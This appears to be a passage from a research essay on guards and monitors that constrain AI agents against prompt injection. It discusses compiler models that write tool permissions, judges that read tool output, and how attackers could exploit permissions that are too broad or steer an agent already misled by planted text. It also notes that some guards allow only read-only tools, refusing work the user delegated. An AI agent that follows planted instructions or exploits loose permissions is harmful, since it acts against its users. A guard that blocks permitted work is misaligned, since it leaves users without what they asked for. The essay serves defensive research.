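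For many action-open tasks, the guards Progent and DRIFT avoid the problem by permitting only read-only tools. This helps explain why, in tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks on such tasks succeeded no more than 11 percent of the time against either guard. It also prevents the agent from doing what the user delegated. Such refusals barely lower scores on AgentDojo, because it has so few action-open tasks.

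### A model that sets limits for another model

Critics can object that these designs are circular. Developers add a guard because they don't trust a language model to stay within the user's wishes, but then use a language model to infer those wishes. If the compiler misreads the request, even a monitor that works perfectly will enforce the wrong limits.

The usual reply is that the compiler works before any hostile text arrives. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* states that planted text can't affect the limits AuthGraph's planner writes if the planner receives nothing from the agent's run. The reasoning is sound, but a compiler can still make mistakes without planted text. If it turns "email it to Alice" into permission to email anyone, an attacker can use that permission without having influenced it. Someone with access to the same product could also try common requests, learn which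 ones produce broad permissions, and plant text to exploit them.

The reply is weaker once the task is under way. AuthGraph's planner reads outside text whenever it replans. In ToolFence, the judge that reviews concrete calls can receive excerpts of tool output of up to 400 characters. The judge that adds permissions can work without such text, but it reviews proposals from an agent that may already be following an attacker's plan. The AgentLAB results suggest this indirect influence can be enough.

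A compiler that makes errors can still be useful if they are rare and don't tend to occur in the same tasks as the agent's errors. The compiler writes a short set of permissions once, while the agent makes many decisions, some of them after reading hostile text. Software can check parts of the permission set, and a user or administrator can inspect it before work begins.

Suppose planted text misleads an agent in 20 percent of attacked tasks, and the permissions are too broad to stop the attack in 5 percent. If the two failures are independent, the attacker succeeds in 1 percent of tasks. If the agent is misled in every task where the permissions are too broad, the attacker succeeds in 5 percent. Vague requests could well cause both failures, so assuming independence would be optimistic.

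### Measuring errors in the permissions

ToolFence measures errors in the permissions added during a task. In the test that let through 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals, the monitor allowed all 227 legitimate ones. These figures don't cover the compiler's first set of permissions. Ameur and colleagues came closer to testing that step when they tried IntentFlow with contracts that a model had extracted, but they don't report how often each field was correct, and they acknowledge that later checks may have hidden extraction errors.

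A direct test would start with real requests from all three of Ma and colleagues' categories. Several people would independently mark a set of possible calls for each request as acceptable or unacceptable. The set should include the needed steps, and versions of them with a different recipient, amount or file, or with an extra repetition. The compiler would then write permissions from the request and an ordinary list of tools, without help from the researchers. Two rates would describe its errors:

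omission rate = acceptable calls refused / all acceptable calls

excess rate = unacceptable calls allowed / all unacceptable calls

A single accuracy score would not distinguish omitted permissions, which make the agent less useful, from excess permissions, which make it less safe. Researchers should also report the share of requests with at least one seriously excessive permission, since an attacker may need only one. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this share is below 1 percent would take about 300 independent requests with no such error.

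The same test should continue while the agent carries out the task, with attackers who know how the judge works and can revise their text after each refusal. If the excess rate stayed low at both stages, the circularity objection would be much weaker. If it stayed low only at the first stage, developers would have reason to keep the compiler but have a person or a fixed policy decide on additions.

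When people who read the same request disagree about whether it covers a tool call, a better compiler can't recover the answer from the user's words. The guard would then need a company rule or have to ask the user. The share of requests that people marked differently would show how often this happens.
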